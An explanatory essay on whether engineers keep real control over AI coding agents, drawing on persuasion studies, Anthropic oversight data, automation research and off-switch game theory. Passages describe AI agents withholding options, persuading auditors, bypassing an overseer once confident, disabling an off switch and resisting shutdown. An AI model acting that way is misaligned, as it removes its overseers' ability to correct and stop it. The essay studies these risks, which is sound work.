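At the online shop, the agents can gain effective authority in at least four ways while the engineer keeps the right to approve every change.

AI agents can come to know more about a team's code than the engineer they work with. Suppose the engineer wrote most of the refunds code two years ago, and the agents have since rewritten it. To find out whether a change will cause errors in the tax report, the engineer now has to ask the agent that proposed the change. The engineer's skills may also fade with disuse, which would make the agent's answer harder to check.

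The agents can also choose which options the engineer sees. An agent might offer a new payment provider or a faster fraud check, and the engineer might choose well between them without ever considering a third option, paying small refunds at once with no check. The agent may simply have stopped after thinking of two ideas, rather than hiding the third. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate also decides which findings to pass on. They show that when the two sides want sufficiently different things, the subordinate does better by withholding information that would help the superior investigate.

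Speed can also shift effective authority from the engineer to the agents. If four agents each produce a change every ten minutes, the engineer receives 24 an hour. If a careful reading takes 15 minutes, the engineer can read only four of them and must leave the other 20 waiting or approve them after a glance. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior investigates less when a decision is urgent, because a project earns nothing while it waits for her. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI model, Claude, writes more of the code.

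When a firm uses software to decide what deserves a person's attention, the software also controls what people see. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

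Finally, an agent can persuade the engineer.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

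The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since three of the four groups below competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
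| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the rematch the AI still led by 4.1 points.

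The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the experimenters limited it to a debater's speed and length. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

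In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

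The engineer's situation differs from that of these participants, who talked to strangers in online studies, mostly about politics. The experimenters had told the AI to persuade, and nobody tells a refund agent to do that. The engineer also knows the subject. Among people who knew more about the issue, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller, but it was still 5.4 points, compared with 7.0. Persuasion wears off in a few months, but that doesn't much help someone who has to approve a change this afternoon.

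These results matter most if an agent pursues a goal its supervisor does not share. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that such an AI could persuade the people who audit it. Even an agent with no such goal could have some of the same effect if it writes a long, confident case for each change and the engineer takes length as a sign of quality.

### Centaurs and Minotaurs

*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) describes two kinds of human-AI team. In a Centaur team, named after the creature with a human head and a horse's body, a person frames the problem, directs the work and has the last word, with AI helping. In a Minotaur team, named after the creature with a bull's head and a human body, the AI drives the work, while people supervise it, deal with exceptions, carry the responsibility and keep a formal override. Jadad's scale also has a "Co-equal"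 position between them, where each side can change the direction of the work, and positions at the ends for people alone and AI alone.

One of his Minotaur examples is a hospital where an AI system sets the order in which patients are treated, and clinicians have limited power to change that order. He thinks teams drift from Centaur towards Minotaur as the AI becomes more capable and people challenge it less. The teams' titles, committees and signatures stay the same, so managers may be the last to notice the shift.

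To place a team on the scale, Jadad asks who frames the problem, who produces the options, who challenges them, who redirects the work, who decides and who answers for the result. The engineer in the second row of the first table still formally decides and answers for the result, but the agents now do most of the other tasks. The questions are useful, but Jadad offers no measurements of how common Minotaur teams are or how fast teams drift. He also acknowledges that the type of team may make no consistent difference to performance.

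### What coding sessions show

The best data on how people share decisions with agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users approve each action by default, but can let the agent approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

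Experienced users interrupted more often than less experienced ones, which suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, where a turn is one instruction and the work that follows it, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. With four turns per session, that is an increase from roughly one interruption every five sessions to one every three.

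Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement much like this, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking permission, and the superior can reverse the decision afterwards at some loss to herself. She does so only if she would lose more by letting the mistake stand. The experienced user has similarly moved from being in the loop to being on it.

Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people who always wanted it but took a while to change the setting. An interruption also doesn't necessarily show much control over the plan. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, while only 5% of interruptions changed what the user was asking for.

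Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these cases, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. This gives the user a say at a useful moment, but the agent chooses both when to ask and which approaches to offer.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as made by the user or by Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

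Planning and execution decisions are connected. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Users who leave the planning to Claude therefore also have fewer chances to give instructions. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, about eight times as much as the AI wrote per message in the persuasion experiments, although much of Claude's text is presumably code.

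A 70% share of planning decisions is much more than nominal authority. But the figure doesn't weight decisions by importance, so one about the colour of a button could count as much as one about who can see customers' bank details. Choosing a programming language counts as execution, yet it can limit a business's options for years. The study also leaves out sessions without a user taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

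### Research that AI leads

AI companies have begun to publish similar figures for their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for level AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint, AI at AL4 completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, whereas at AL3 it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

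AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and Anthropic found none at AL5. In six months, about a quarter of the work moved to a level where a person states the aim and watches. That is close to Jadad's description of a Minotaur team, though it depends on how much the supervisors change.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Human direction can involve very different amounts of control, from correcting the plan every hour to stating the task and coming back for the result.

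eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the current arrangement as one in which people decide what needs doing and several agents take on limited pieces of it, with 3.1 days of agent work for each human working day. OpenAI's next target would change that. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which, as Fortune (2026) explains, could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. People would then be handing over part of the goal as well as the plan.

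### Lost control or sensible delegation

These figures are consistent with people losing control without noticing, but also with people handing over work they don't need to do themselves, as any good manager would.

The coding sessions offer some support for the second account. Users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task set off about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices, and their sessions reached a verified success about twice as often. If delegating mainly meant losing control, the people who understood least would probably delegate the most. However, the classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely users gave directions, so it may have rated as experts people who are good at delegating.

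Feng and colleagues stress that autonomy can also be a deliberate choice. A team that decides to require its approval only for changes to the payments code keeps more control than one that drifts into the same arrangement.

People do not always delegate the right decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. The coding data also cannot show where a user's decisions came from, so someone who picks one of three plans written by Claude may count as having made a planning decision.

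Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring a subordinate's real authority by counting how often the superior overrules the subordinate, but they warn that subordinates stop proposing what they know the superior will refuse. If the engineer rejected every change to the fraud check in January, the agents may have a standing instruction to leave it alone by March. Rejections would then fall to zero because the engineer is getting their way, but the same would happen if the engineer had stopped reading the proposed changes.

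All these numbers come from companies that sell agents and have an interest in showing that their agents are both capable and under control. Claude did much of the classifying of its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate work done by AI is risky.

For everyday coding, sensible delegation is probably the better description so far. People mostly delegate the execution, can run the code to see whether it works, and interrupt more as they gain experience. Anthropic cautions that the same shift may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. AI research is harder to judge, because the share of the work that Claude leads has grown so quickly and a supervisor who gives only a high-level instruction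 has already delegated much of the planning.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, whether delegation pays off depends on *α*, the value of the agent's choices compared with the engineer's own. In the example, it paid off when *α* was above about 0.76. The engineer can estimate *α* only by working out what he or she would have chosen and comparing it with the agent's choice, but a good agent makes this work seem unnecessary. An engineer who investigates one change in ten could take a long time to notice if *α* fell from 0.9 to 0.5 after an update to the agents.

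## Whether the person in charge can still oversee the work

Checking one change in ten helps only if the engineer can tell a good change from a bad one. An engineer who has lost that ability can still approve or refuse every change, but then nobody is judging the work. According to an argument much older than AI agents, automation itself takes that ability away.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about computer-controlled industrial plants and aircraft. She starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the computer and take over when it fails.

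Operators who only watch an automated process get no practice at taking over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A once-skilled operator who now only watches may be a beginner again. If the readings swing after they take over, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was clumsy. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

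The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who steps in during an emergency has no time for that and must act on very little information.

Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display for operators, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

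Firms install the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. Even an alert operator who could not have worked out the right answer can judge only whether the computer's answer looks acceptable.

At the online shop, the agents might handle every routine change for two years. Then a bank changes the format of its payment messages, and several hundred customers get their refund twice. The agents cannot find the cause, so the shop calls the engineer. The engineer would have learned how that part of the code behaves by making the routine changes, but has not worked on it since the agents took it over.

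Bainbridge draws on studies of operators for several of these steps, but she does not measure how fast skills fade. Parts of her argument also don't apply well to software. A reactor operator may have seconds to act, whereas an engineer can usually restore the old code and then take hours to find the fault. An engineer with four agents also has too much to look at, unlike the plant operators, who had too little.

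### When the user is also the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current agents make this worse.

They attribute the problem partly to the user and the overseer usually being the same person. The engineer wants the new refund code finished and is also supposed to stop it if it is dangerous, so every refusal delays the engineer's own work. An agent also produces reasoning, plans, commands and messages to other agents faster than anyone can follow. Even a simple question, such as why it changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

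Agents also keep asking for permission, and after approving dozens of harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to new ones. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it, makes this worse. So does anchoring, because people who see the machine's answer before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it.

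The clinicians who kept their own wrong diagnoses had at least reached them before seeing the AI's answer, whereas an engineer who opens an agent's finished change sees the agent's answer before forming one of their own.

Finally, Mitchell and colleagues describe how poor oversight can make later agents harder to oversee, even if nobody intends it. Companies train models partly on how people respond to them. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, the company counts the approval as a success. Training then favours plans that are confident, short and easy to skim, which give the next tired user even less reason to object.

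Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, so its claims are only as strong as the research it cites. That research gives reasonably good evidence that overseers take shortcuts. For example, experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But this doesn't show that these developers used to check more carefully.

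The evidence that people's thinking gets worse comes largely from activities other than overseeing agents. Early results from one small field of research suggest that people have weaker connectivity between parts of the brain while they write essays with a language model. The claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting decline is an inference from such results. The training loop is even more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

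They do consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

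The rate alone proves very little. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and consider two people who each approve 970:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 970 |
| Catches none | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 970 |

In general, if a share *h* of requests is harmful, and the reviewer refuses a share *c* of the harmful ones and a share *w* of the harmless ones, the share refused is

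*hc* + (1 − *h*)*w*

The approval rate gives only this total, which many combinations of *c* and *w* can produce. Measuring *c* requires showing people requests already known to be harmful.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

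The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the automated check stopped it in 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers stopped 6 that the check missed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in these figures, though some of the decline could be because the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts.

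If users in the earlier example caught harmful requests at the testers' rate, they would stop between one and two of the ten. About 29 of their 30 refusals would be of harmless requests. Ignoring the time spent reading, this review is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about 21 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a harmless one. Even a distracted reviewer can therefore be better than none, since deleting the customer database would easily do that much damage.

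Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the agent, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It reports that business users of the check submit about 25% more code changes. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer responsible for customers' money. Anthropic does not say how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands during the experiment, which a software company would also want to know.

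It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This evidence is weaker, because people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, and a model did the grading.

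These weaknesses probably don't account for the whole gap. To match the automated check in the experiment, an engineer would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Software is probably better at screening single commands than a person who has been clicking for an hour. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

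Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, or users may ask for changes as a matter of taste. But plans also come up less often, and users can compare them with what they wanted, which is hard to do late in a long run of technical commands. A person who lets software screen the commands can therefore keep some control over the plan. But that person also has to trust the software, which leaves open Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails.

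### Whether people lose their skills

Doctors provide the best evidence on deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

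This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, mentions the season, existing trends and differences between the patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against blaming AI alone. This was the only study the review found with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills.

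A Norwegian trial provides contrary evidence. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

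An odds ratio below 1 in the last column means that doctors were less likely to find something after they had worked with AI:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards | Odds ratio, afterwards against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
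| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement or decline. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so the result for this group is imprecise.

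The two results for experienced doctors conflict less than they appear to. Their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a modest loss of skill would fit both, though the studies used different measures, which limits the comparison. The Norwegian doctors had also done only about 180 examinations each with AI, and found no more with it than without it. They may never have relied on it, and so had little reason to lose their own skill. Neither study can show the effect of working with AI for ten years.

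In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on those values. In their example, someone who has satellite navigation can safely lose the ability to navigate by the stars. An engineer can probably also safely forget the exact wording of a database command, but forgetting how a customer could be paid twice is much more serious, because no one else on the team is checking the agents' work for that mistake.

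### Handing over judgment

People can also stop using judgment they still have. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to sort the conversations by whether each could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions that did not fit the user's values.

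They measured mainly the potential for these outcomes, because a conversation seldom shows what a person really values or does next. A severe risk of false beliefs, for example, could mean that Claude confirmed a delusion. Anthropic's account of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
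| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs of actual harm were rarer than most of these. About 1 conversation in 2,100 contained evidence that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and about 1 in 5,600 that someone had acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and then regretted it, saying it did not sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 severe cases a day.

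In most of these conversations, people asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the right, and Claude did not push them towards a decision. They rarely disagreed with its answer.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. The study therefore gives little reason to worry about an engineer's judgment of code, but it is more relevant to a manager who asks an AI system which of two employees to dismiss.

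Users' ratings matter for the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below normal when there were signs that users had acted on the advice or adopted Claude's moral judgment, but users who had adopted false beliefs kept rating Claude well. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind companies use in place of human ratings during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers, it sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

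Ratings can therefore reward answers that weaken people's judgment, which the loop depends on. Nobody has yet shown that training on these ratings made Claude more likely to give such answers. Moderate and severe cases did become more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers cannot say why. Different people may have been giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to ask about personal matters. Anthropic says that flattery, the most common cause of false beliefs in the study, has been declining across model generations.

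The classification is also fairly rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could rate a mild case as moderate and still be within one level. The severe rates are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as exact figures.

### Evidence that people can oversee well

The main evidence against this gloomy picture comes from the experiments with birds and hotel reviews, which suggested that people who know a task well are better at judging an AI's work on it. Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it more often than beginners do, which does not fit the idea that people simply become more careless the longer they work with AI.

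The evidence from colonoscopy is less clear. With AI, the inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps, but the experienced ones did not. In a Danish trial of the same AI system, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies found adenomas in 59.9% of patients with AI and 47.3% without it. The gain among less experienced doctors was too small to distinguish from chance. Both trials measured what doctor and AI found together, so a doctor could do well just by looking wherever the AI pointed, without noticing what it had missed.

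Training may help people use AI, though the physicians who had learned to work with a language model still scored lower than the model alone. Bainbridge thought training could prepare operators for emergencies, but an instructor cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators need general strategies as well as drills. She also observed that frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

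Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and records from agents would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong, and that a fluent one can make people trust an answer they should have questioned. Reading explanations also takes attention that a tired overseer lacks. The evidence is stronger for making people think before they see the AI's answer, which reduced overreliance in experiments, though people may like such systems less.

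The case for experience is the strongest of the three, but it depends on people who learned their trade before agents did most of the work. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. The shop's engineer wrote the refunds code by hand and can still recognise a change that would pay someone twice. A successor who learned the system mainly by approving what the agents wrote might miss it.

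## When an AI teammate accepts correction

Even an engineer who spots the change that would pay someone twice can protect customers only if the agent stops when told to. Control therefore also depends on deference, meaning that the AI waits for a person's decision and accepts it, even a decision to switch it off.

An agent can have a reason to keep running even if it has no wish to survive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent that gets a point for every refund it processes still earns points while it is paying people twice, but earns none after someone stops it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a general result of this kind for agents that simply maximise expected reward, where disasters still earn some reward, shutdown earns none, and the agent can tamper with the reward itself.

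Researchers call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its developers' attempts to change it or turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the best way to shut down depends on the circumstances. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database, stopping instantly could leave the records split between the old database and the new one, so the engineer might prefer that the agent finish the batch. The paper also drops an earlier requirement that an agent never try to bring about its own shutdown, because perhaps an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe should encourage people to stop it.

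### Assistance games

One way to make an AI accept correction is to change what it is trying to achieve. Developers usually give an AI a fixed goal or score, which makes anyone who interrupts it an obstacle. In an assistance game, the AI tries to get a person what they want without knowing exactly what that is. The person cannot write it down completely either, so the AI has to learn from what they say and do.

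The engineer may have asked for faster refunds without saying how much extra fraud the shop would accept. When the engineer rejects a change that skips the check on large refunds, an agent in an assistance game learns something about what it is supposed to do, whereas an agent with a fixed goal only loses time.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) discusses this approach alongside two others. Developers can try to make an AI indifferent to shutdown, or make it behave as if shutdown will never happen. An assistance game is meant to give the AI a positive reason to let people correct it, which the other two approaches do not.

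### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. The AI has an action in mind that would be worth *U* to the person. It doesn't know *U*, but has some idea of how likely each value is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, getting round the person if necessary. On average, this is worth *E*[*U*], the expected value of *U*.
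- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational person who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is above zero and stops it if *U* is below zero. The result is whichever is larger, *U* or 0, so waiting is worth

*E*[max(*U*, 0)]

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as both of theirs:

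*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

For the AI, waiting for a rational person to decide is therefore never worse than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the AI thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly, even if it is almost certain the plan is good.

The result holds only if the person's decision carries information about *U*. If lightning sometimes hit the off switch at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. An agent that believed the engineer's refusals were equally random would have the same reason to bypass the engineer as to protect the switch from lightning.

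Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, stress that the game describes any situation in which an AI can either decide for itself or leave the decision to a person. It therefore applies to an agent that might change a customer database as well as to one with an off switch.

#### When the person can be wrong

Suppose an agent thinks that a new fraud check would be worth +10 to the shop with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. If it installs the check at once, the shop can expect

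0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it waits for someone who always judges correctly, the shop gets the 10 and avoids the loss:

0.7 × 10 = 7

Now suppose the engineer is right 80% of the time, whether the change is good or bad. The engineer will approve 80% of good changes, but also 20% of bad ones:

0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4

The agent still does much better by waiting. The picture changes as it becomes more confident that the new check is good:

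| Agent's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 7.9 |

At 0.99, an agent that wants the best result for the shop will no longer wait for this engineer.

More generally, let *p* be the agent's confidence, *r* the chance that the person judges correctly, *G* the gain from a good action and *L* the loss from a bad one. Waiting beats acting when

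*r*/(1 − *r*) > *pG*/((1 − *p*)*L*)

This adds the size of the gains and losses to the earlier condition for a helpful override. For the engineer who is right 80% of the time, the left-hand side is 4, and the agent stops waiting when its confidence passes about 89%. At 99% confidence, it would wait only for someone who was right more than 98% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes more mistakes when little is at stake, and find the same tradeoff between the AI's uncertainty and the person's errors. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not.

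An AI that defers because it is uncertain will therefore defer less as it grows more confident or the person becomes less reliable. In the refunds team, both could happen at once, because the agents are improving while the engineer gets less practice.

If the agent's 0.99 is accurate, the shop does better by about 1.8 when the agent acts without waiting for the engineer. But if the true probability is still 0.7, acting has an expected gain of only 1, compared with 4.4 for waiting. The agent uses the same estimate to decide whether the change is good and whether to ask about it, so an error in that estimate can produce a bad plan and also remove the check that might have caught it.

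Developers also can't solve the problem by making an AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct, but an underconfident one will be ineffective. They find that extra doubt reduces an AI's effectiveness more when it has more actions to choose from, and a refund agent writing a long program has a great many.

#### Other ways to find out

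The game also assumes that waiting has no downside and that the AI can learn about *U* only from the person. At a confidence of 0.99, waiting for even a perfect judge is worth just 0.2 more than acting at once, so the AI will not wait if the delay reduces the value by more than 0.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch and learn what it needs before deciding. Suppose the agent starts out 70% confident in its plan but can run a test that gives the right answer 95% of the time. Relying on the test is worth about 6.4, compared with 4.4 for waiting for the engineer. A good result raises the agent's confidence to about 98%, so it acts. A bad result lowers it to about 11%, so it drops the plan. The agent has no reason to consult the engineer in either case.

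An engineer might be happy with this if the test shows whether the code runs. But the agent could also predict the engineer's answer from three years of their messages. If the prediction were good enough, the agent would have no reason in this model to ask, though the engineer might still want to be asked.

### Obedience and mistaken assumptions

Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, accept that an AI following a person's interests will sometimes disobey, and argue that people should want this in the long run. A blindly obedient AI carries out mistaken orders along with good ones. In the last row of the table, that AI would get the shop 7.9 instead of 9.7.

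Milli and colleagues also show how this can go wrong. If the AI's picture of what a person wants leaves out something that matters to them, the AI obeys less than it should. If the picture includes things that don't matter, the AI obeys more, but still does better than a blindly obedient AI. They therefore recommend giving the AI a more detailed picture than it seems to need, so that it errs towards obedience.

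One proposed warning sign is an AI that would rather disobey a person's first order. An AI that infers a person's preferences from their orders has little else to go on at that point, so it should nearly always agree. If it doesn't, its model of the person is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is more worried about the assumptions programmers build in. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. Carey constructs cases in which an error in the AI's set of possible goals removes its incentive to follow a shutdown command.

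Suppose a programmer forgot that a new fraud check could do harm, so the only value of *U* the agent can consider is +10. When the engineer orders it to stop, the order ought to be evidence of a problem, but the agent can't consider the possibility of harm, so it can only conclude that the engineer has made a mistake. Further orders won't help, because the agent will explain them in the same way.

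Carey argues that a shutdown command should work under weaker assumptions. For instance, it could depend on one small piece of code that people have checked, instead of on everything the AI believes about human preferences. At the shop, a separate program might cut off the agents' access when the engineer presses a button. Carey also discusses difficulties with simple ways to guarantee this, and a capable agent might find a way around the program.

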